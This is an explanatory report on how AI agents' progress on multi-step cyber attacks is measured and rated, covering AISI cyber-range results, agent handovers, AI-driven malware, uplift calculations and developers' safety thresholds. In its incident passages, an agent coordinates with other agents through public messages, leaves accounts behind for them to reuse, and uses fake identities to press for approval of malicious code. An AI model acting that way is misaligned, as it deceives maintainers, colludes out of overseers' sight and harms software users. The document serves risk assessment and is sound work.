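AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how far agents get in a long attack. The attack on one range, The Last Ones, starts inside the network and requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a fixed budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8. Larger budgets increased progress, but the best single run stopped at step 22.

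In a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) reports results for Opus 4.6, presumably with a larger budget. Its runs completed an average of 15.6 steps, nearly half of the attack. They ranged from 11 to 22 steps, and none completed the whole attack.

Judging by the spread, the model was probably failing at a few hard steps rather than making occasional slips. If every step had been equally difficult, an average of 15.6 would mean about a 95% chance of success at each one. About 40% of runs would then have ended before step 11, and about 20% would have finished. In ten runs, the number AISI usually averages, the chance that every run reached step 11 would be less than 1%. Rerunning an agent helps with slips, but getting past a hard step takes a better model or a person who knows how.

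Later models did finish. The completions in this table come from several of AISI's tests between April and December 2026.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
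| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model can reliably complete single tasks and still fail to join them together. AISI reports that the later Mythos Preview succeeded every time on six separate tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, but failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts.

Cost estimates went out of date just as quickly. In April, Bowley calculated that a successful Mythos Preview attack on The Last Ones cost about $2,900–3,500, while a human expert would need 14 hours and charge $1,750–2,625. Within weeks, the later version had doubled the success rate, which would halve the model's cost per success if each run cost the same. AISI has since put the expert's time at roughly 20 hours, or $2,500–3,800 at Bowley's rates. Together, these two changes would make the model cheaper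 than the expert.

The most recent range, Zero Energy, is harder because its designers didn't plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it nearly completes The Last Ones, so its high average on that network did not predict any success on this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

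The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. The firewall attacker could not do this work when commands failed.

The perfect score, twelve successes out of twelve, is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold. However, they had no passwords or internet access.

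### When a second AI takes over

It may be hard to tell why an agent stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. Whoever continues the attack has to know how to do the step if the model lacked the skill, but a fresh start with good notes may be enough if it failed to sustain the plan.

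An AI model, as well as a person, can continue partly finished work. In RAND's retest, one model found and used the progress another model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. The time and cost figures for that run may therefore be lower than they would have been from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could exploit real systems in the same way if the owners don't fully clean up after an earlier attack.

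AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more deliberate handover, in which an agent in a July 2026 test posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Claude similarly kept detailed records for the espionage operators, which let a new session or a different operator pick up where the last one had stopped.

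Two models with different weaknesses can do far better together than either does alone. Suppose an attack has two stages. Model A completes the first stage 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while Model B's rates are 20% and 80%. Alone, A completes the attack in 9% of attempts and B in 16%. If A does the first stage and B the second, the rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. This assumes that B can use A's results as effectively as its own. A poor handover would lower the rate.

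An assessor who tests each model separately would miss this. A better test is to give the stalled output and the first agent's notes to the strongest other models available to the attacker. An attacker could also save money by using a cheap model for the easy steps and paying for a better one only after the first one stalls. A full-length run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

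### Malware that consults a model

Some malicious programs leave part of the work to a model after they reach the victim's computer. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first such programs it had found and described the technique as nascent. One queried a model for ways to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. It still seemed to be in testing and could not break into anything, according to The Record's *New malware uses AI to adapt*. A Russian-linked group was already using another against Ukrainian targets, and that program got its commands from a model instead of carrying them in its code.

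The second program's file contains no commands because the model supplies them when the program runs. An assessor who examined only the file might list the missing commands as a gap and call the program unfinished. The assessor therefore has to test the program together with its model.

The developers of these agents also plan for the model's mistakes. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May 2026, sends a model a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes the model chooses. Its instructions to the model include rules against inventing things. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program, consults up to four models before each action and acts on the most common answer. Voting can filter out one model's odd suggestion, but it won't help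 when the models make the same mistake.

There is little evidence that this last design works in practice. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, notes that the Cisco researchers who analysed CLOSEDQUORUM have not confirmed any use against real victims, and that the public sample contains only dummy login details. An attacker would still have to get the program onto a computer and provide working accounts with the AI companies. The design removes some repair work, but it also lets those companies interrupt the program by refusing requests or closing the accounts.

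### Where trying again stops helping

The debugging loop works best when the agent can see each failure and failing has no consequences. Neither condition holds on a defended network. A security team that detects an intruder has no reason to alert it, so the agent may not know it has been detected. Each retry also gives the team another chance to notice the agent.

Evasion may be improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets also failed. AISI's result doesn't contradict Irregular's, because Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team. Both AISI and RAND have called for tests with active defenders.

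*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases show what agents can do to poorly protected systems, but they give little evidence about well-defended ones. In AISI's July incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused. AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

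An agent cannot fix every mistake by trying again. The JADEPUFFER agent could repair a failed login but could not recover the lost key to the victim's records. An agent can rehearse a step on a copy first, but only if it has a copy and recognises in advance that the step is irreversible. Otherwise, its speed leaves the operator less time to intervene.

Physical work limits the loop because an agent can revise a protocol in seconds but can't run it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The study measured only the writing, and someone would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the protocol.

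## Turning the evidence into a rating

Suppose an AI system writes an exploit that completes four of the five steps in an attack and then stops. These invented figures show what three kinds of attacker could do with it.

| Attacker | Writing an exploit from scratch | Finishing the AI's exploit | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing student | Would never finish | Would never finish | None |
| Skilled criminal | 40 hours | 10 hours | 75% |
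| State hacking team | 8 hours | 1 hour | 88% |

The same evidence can produce different ratings, so the assessor has to choose a scoring rule first. Crediting only working code would give this exploit a score of zero, while counting steps would give it 80%. Counting the work saved gives zero, 75% or 88%, depending on the attacker, and assuming that the state team finishes the job gives 100%.

### Four rules for crediting unfinished work

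If an output gets no credit until it works, the result is hard to dispute. Anyone can rerun the test, nobody has to guess what a criminal could repair, and convincing fakes score zero. But an output that a skilled criminal could get working in ten hours also scores zero. Assessors can partly fix this by letting an agent debug the output before they score it, so that the score includes the repairs software can make. This works well for exploit code, and it works better as agents improve. It doesn't work for laboratory protocols, which usually need a person to carry them out, or for gaps that only a person can fill, such as a missing password.

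Giving credit by share of steps picks up progress that pass/fail scoring misses, and it doesn't require human participants. But the score depends on how the test's author divided up the task. If the author splits the last step into three, the same exploit drops from 80% (four steps out of five) to 57% (four out of seven). Weighting the steps would solve this in principle. However, the right weight for a step is how much it changes the chance that somebody completes the attack, and an assessor who can estimate that chance no longer needs to count steps. The rule is still useful for comparing successive models on the same list of steps.

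Giving credit for repair work saved comes closest to measuring what the attacker gains, but saving hours doesn't always change whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an AI output saves a skilled criminal 75% of the work. A criminal with 20 free hours can now complete an attack that was out of reach, but one with 5 hours still can't, and one with 100 hours would have succeeded anyway. An assessor can account for this by converting hours into a chance of success within the time each attacker has. This also works for beginners who couldn't complete the attack from scratch and so have no baseline time to compare with. However, these chances have to be measured in expensive trials or estimated by experts, whose estimates tend to be too low.

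The most cautious rule is to rate the output as if the most capable attacker in the threat model had completed it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its assessors do. A finished exploit can also spread to people who could not have repaired the original output.

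But an assessor who applies this rule literally will credit the AI with the attacker's own skill. The state team could have written the exploit alone in a day, and a skilled enough attacker could complete almost any partial output. Supporters of the rule can reply that the assessor should subtract what the same attacker would achieve without the AI. In the example, the AI then gets credit only for saving seven hours, which matters little to a state.

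The subtraction also weakens the argument about spreading. Suppose ten experts each have a 60% chance of finishing an exploit without AI, and any who succeed will publish it. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so the exploit would almost certainly have become public anyway. The cautious rule deserves the most weight when even the best attackers would probably have failed without AI.

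Most ratings are best based on the repair work saved, expressed as each kind of attacker's chance of success. The pass/fail result then gives a minimum, and the expert's completed version gives a maximum.

### Counting the extra successes

For each tier of attackers, the calculation is:

extra successes = attempts × (chance of success with the output − baseline chance)

The assessor adds up the tiers and then weights each success by the harm it would do. The threat model supplies the tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to name the attacker and the stages at which AI would be necessary or a significant advantage.

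Here is an invented example for one year:

| Tier | Attempts | Baseline chance | Chance with the output | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Intermediates | 100 | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| Experts | 10 | 60% | 70% | 1 |
| Total | 1,110 | | | 25 |

These attackers would succeed 12 times on average without the output and 37 times with it. The uplift ratio is 5 for both novices and intermediates, but intermediates add five times as many successes as novices do.

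Now suppose an agent does the repairs, and the novices' chance of success rises to 20%. This adds 1,000 × (20% − 0.1%) = 199 successes, which raises the total from 25 to about 220 even if nothing changes for the other tiers. The faults in the original output were mainly holding back novices, the largest group of attackers. A rating that relies on those faults can therefore become wrong when attackers get a better repair tool, even if the output stays the same.

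Severity can change which tier matters most. Suppose a successful attack costs victims $50,000 on average if a novice carries it out, $200,000 if an intermediate does and $10 million if an expert does. Four extra successes by novices then add $0.2 million in harm, 20 by intermediates add $4 million and one by an expert adds $10 million. The one expert success accounts for 70% of the $14.2 million total.

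With the agent, total harm rises by about 70%, to about $24 million, even though successes increase almost ninefold. This assumes that a novice with an agent does the same damage per success as a novice without one. If the agent also chose richer victims or got further into their networks, harm would increase much more.

An average is less informative for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because a single success would be a catastrophe. The assessor can instead calculate the chance of at least one success. If 20 groups each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%. If an AI output raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 9.5%. Both calculations assume that the groups succeed or fail independently.

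### How uncertain inputs change the answer

The table changes one input at a time in the invented example.

| Change | Extra successes | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $14.2 million |
| Novices reach 2% instead of 0.5% | 40 | $15.0 million |
| AI attracts 3,000 novice attempts instead of 1,000 | 35 | $14.7 million |
| Intermediates reach 40% instead of 25% | 40 | $17.2 million |
| Experts reach 90% instead of 70% | 27 | $34.2 million |
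| An agent takes novices to 20% | 220 | $24.0 million |

The experts hardly matter to an assessor who cares about the number of attacks, but for one who cares about total harm, an error in the experts' success rate matters more than any other error in the table. Doing this arithmetic before paying for a trial is worthwhile because it shows which group to recruit.

In the third row, AI encourages more people to try, so the assessor can't use the same number of attempts with and without AI. Novices succeed 3,000 × 0.5% = 15 times with AI and 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 time without it, a difference of 14.

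The novices' success rates are the hardest to measure because they are so low. A trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the trials of novices so far have been far smaller. If 150 novices try to repair the output and all of them fail, their true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. The total in the example could then be from about 20 to 40 extra successes.

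Vaccaro and colleagues propose designing trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. They also want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any effect lies below a stated limit. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because small trials often miss real effects. This is good advice for the lower tiers, but a fivefold limit could never flag the experts in the example, because their 60% baseline cannot rise fivefold. For them, the limit should be in percentage points or expected harm.

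The assessor may also be unsure whether an agent will be able to do the repairs while the rating is in use. If there is a 10% chance of this, the expected number of extra successes is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 220 = 44.5. Almost half of these come from the unlikely case in which an agent can do the repairs.

Several inputs can be wrong in the same direction for the same reason. If the testers used poor prompts, for example, they will have underestimated the success rate for every tier. The rating should therefore come with a range and an explanation of which input affects it most.

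### Why benchmark success is not risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark covers the hazard and only part of the frequency, because attackers don't adopt every technique that works. It doesn't measure the number of attempts or the harm from each success. Attackers are more likely to adopt a technique that cuts costs, reaches more victims, takes less skill or avoids detection.

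Phishing emails are their main example. AI could write convincing ones by the end of 2022, and it seemed to offer criminals most of these advantages. Yet reports of phishing to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023. An industry group's counts rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell sharply, a drop the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what had limited the criminals.

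In the calculation, better emails barely changed the chance of success because something else was the obstacle. The benchmarks may also have tested the wrong quality. Some scammers are thought to write obviously suspicious emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, and a test of fluent writing would not measure this.

The argument justifies estimating the missing quantities, but not assuming that they are small. Crime statistics from 2023 are weak evidence about agents that can carry out most of an attack, and Britain's cyber security agency reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks in autumn 2026. Obstacles can also disappear. For example, an attacker's lack of debugging skill is no longer an obstacle when an agent makes the repairs.

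OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that reaching the pass mark doesn't prove the model has it. A low score rules out the capability only if the testers put enough effort into getting the model to perform well.

OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-6 Astra, requiring more than a perfect score on ExploitBench for its highest cyber rating. Besides the test on newer flaws, it had experts lead an assessment against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. One attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. These results are much closer to the harm in the threat model than a benchmark score is, but they don't show how many attackers would use the ability or what damage they would do.

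### How developers describe the human share

Developers' thresholds vary in how precisely they specify how much a person may contribute. The table uses OpenAI's governance framework, version 3.1 of Google's framework (published in April 2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026).

| Threshold | The person's part | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber tier 2 | AI gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | None in the definition |
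| OpenAI, cyber tier 3 | AI develops exploits "without human intervention", or attacks "given only a high-level desired goal" | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, CBRN tier 2 | AI enables "novice actors" to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, CBRN tier 3 | AI enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or completes the engineering "without human intervention" | None in the definition |
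| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | AI can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | AI can replace "scarce human expertise" for a well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, CBRN | AI gives uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI |
| Google, cyber | AI gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | No generative AI |

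Anthropic's threshold table has no row for cyberattacks, though the company uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's third cyber tier is close to a rule that gives no credit until the output works. Its definition includes the words "without human intervention", so a zero-day exploit that a professional must spend an hour fixing doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is. The exploit could still count towards the second tier if it removes an obstacle for a small organisation.

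OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses essentially the same wording for the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework, an older set of internal safety rules. But when OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level, it explained that the model could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition. Someone who checks an agent's work every few hours intervenes but doesn't guide each step. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, who approved the main decisions and left most of the work to Claude, would fit the looser wording but not the stricter one. An assessor should settle which version applies before running any tests.

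OpenAI's biology tiers distinguish between kinds of repair. Examples of the lowest tier include a model that troubleshoots common failures and a model whose information needs expert interpretation. At the second tier, the model's help "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A model that writes a faulty protocol might therefore stay in the lowest tier if a novice has only the text, but reach the second if it also helps the novice find the faults. Assessors need to test the whole exchange between model and novice, not only the first draft.

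The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic describes the attackers in more detail. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Its well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. The threshold on novel weapons depends on whether the model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

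The same faulty protocol could therefore count differently against the two thresholds. Errors that an ordinary PhD scientist would catch may stop the person with a basic background, but they shouldn't lower the rating for the well-resourced team. That team's rating should depend on whether the remaining errors need the rare specialist. An average number of critical errors doesn't show this, so a rating also needs a note of who could find each one.

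#### Google

Google's wording is closest to the calculation above. Its CBRN and cyber thresholds both refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so any division of work between the person and the AI can count if the harm rises enough. But two assessors who agree on the test results could disagree about the rating if one expects 100 attempts and the other 10,000. For CBRN threats, Google ties the uplift to "reference scenarios", which could prevent some of these disagreements if the scenarios fix the number and skill of the attackers.

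#### What follows from crossing a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. Before external release, Google requires a review of the remaining risk, supported by a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable).

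According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of security and misuse safeguards. The policy also recommends that all developers meet a more demanding standard, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

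These consequences give a company a reason to read its thresholds narrowly. A rule for incomplete outputs is more credible if the company writes it down before seeing a model's results.

#### What the EU code asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for a safety and security framework that describes how the developer assesses and reduces serious risks, along with a public summary. OpenAI's governance framework serves as its public summary. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, with sections on identifying risks and defining risk tiers, but warns that the sample may not fully comply.

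OpenAI defines its own tiers, so the code evidently leaves developers some choice about how to treat human help. In its summary, the company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, compares the model with the tiers and allows a safety margin. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. This record should cover repair work. If a developer considers a model acceptable because novices can't fix its exploits, the obvious condition to record is that an agent becomes able to fix them.

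### Subtracting public tools only once

Public tools reduce what a new model adds, but an assessor can easily subtract their effect twice. Suppose the 100 intermediates in the example succeed 5% of the time without AI, 20% with an existing public model and 25% with the new model. The new model adds 20 successes compared with no AI and 5 compared with the public model.

Both figures are correct for their baselines. It is a mistake to reduce the 5 to 1.25 on the grounds that three-quarters of the ability was already available, because the baseline already included the public model.

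Adding up the gains from separate models can also count the same gain more than once. Suppose three companies release similar models, and each model adds 20 successes compared with no AI. Together they add fewer than 60, because the same 100 attackers would mostly use one model in place of another. Adding the figures would make sense only if each model brought in new attackers or solved a different part of the attack.

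Google avoids subtracting twice by considering public models later. It first compares what an attacker can do with the model to what they could do without any generative AI. When deciding whether to release the model, it may then consider equally capable public models with weaker safeguards. This second comparison can justify a release, but it shouldn't lower the capability rating.

Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what is already available. Without that promise, several companies could each point to the others to justify their own models while the total risk kept rising.

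The output may also contain public material. If an AI's attack script mostly copies an existing exploit, the control group should have that exploit too. The AI then gets credit only for what it changed and any time it saved people finding the original.

### Allowing for better prompting and the next model

Attackers can spend months improving the prompts and software around a model, while testers may have only days. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google tries to give its test models suitable software and extra computing time, and sets "alert thresholds" that should trigger a closer look before a model reaches the dangerous level.

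An assessor can include a margin in the calculation by increasing the odds of success. Doubling the probability doesn't always work, because 70% would become 140%. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and doubling those odds gives 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. If better prompting doubles the odds for every tier in the example, the novices' chance rises to about 1%, the intermediates' to 40% and the experts' to 82%. The total rises from 25 extra successes to about 46.

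The factor of two is invented. A real margin should come from evidence, such as how much the success rate rose when testers last switched to better software. Each margin also needs a stated reason. Otherwise one person may add a margin for poor prompting, another may use the top of the confidence interval, and a third may round up to be safe, leaving nobody able to tell what the tests found.

Another kind of margin is to act before a rating is confirmed, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 1 September it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Waiting for that evidence would have left weaker controls in place for more than three weeks. However, the precaution disrupted internal work, which would have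 been harder to defend if the rating had turned out lower.

Models improve so quickly that a rating needs a separate margin for the next one. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

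Human trials take too long to repeat for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new human trials as spot checks or when the prediction crossed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but there are few comparable trials to learn from, and a benchmark becomes useless for prediction once several models score 100%. A new agent can also change who does the repairs, which a formula based on people using chatbots wouldn't capture.

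### A short reporting form

This form contains the minimum another person would need to check a rating. The entries are invented and match the example above.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fault list | The kind of each fault, whether it is silent, and who could fix it | Two faults with error messages; one silent fault that an experienced programmer could find; one missing password |
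| Unaided success rate | Successes, attempts, test conditions and what counted as success | 0 of 40 two-hour runs, with standard defences on |
| Repair work by tier | How many people finished, their hours and the time limit | Within 40 hours: 0 of 150 novices, 5 of 20 intermediates, 7 of 10 experts |
| Baseline | The same task and time limit without the output | 0 of 150 novices, 1 of 20 intermediates, 6 of 10 experts |
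| Other AI tools | What each group could use, including agents | Both groups: any free chatbot, but no coding agent |
| Retest date | A date, and any event that would require an earlier test | 1 March 2027, or as soon as a downloadable agent can make the repairs |

The entry for other AI tools matters as much as the success rates. In this example, it shows that the trial can't support any claim about attackers who use agents.

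If the assessor also measured bits of help or cost per success, those figures belong under repair work and the unaided rate. They can't replace the results for each tier, because neither shows who could finish the job.

The form could supplement a broader reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its six-part checklist covers the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation of the results.

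STREAM asks for many details that the short form leaves out, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the level of agreement between graders. It also asks which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. These questions are especially useful for incomplete outputs, because to answer them the assessor must decide in advance how to credit such outputs.

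The STREAM checklist has no item for faults or the repair work left to each kind of attacker. It deals with benchmarks, where a model usually answers questions and a grader marks them. The fault list and the repair results could go under performance, and the other AI tools under the baseline. The retest date fits beside STREAM's request for predictions about near-term performance. McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

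Like STREAM, the form assesses only how well a test is reported. A developer could fill in every row after a trial with unmotivated participants and a weak model, so a complete form does not prove that the test was good.

Publishing a precise list of the faults in a hazardous protocol could give attackers most of what they need to correct it, so the public version should give only the kinds of fault and the number of each. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body in the report.

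The retest date should depend on the weakest assumption in the rating. If the novices' 0.5% chance of success doubled every three months, it would reach 20% in about 16 months, so testing every six months would give enough warning. But abilities can also jump, as they did on the Zero Energy network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A fixed date alone could miss such a jump, so the form also names an event that requires an earlier test.
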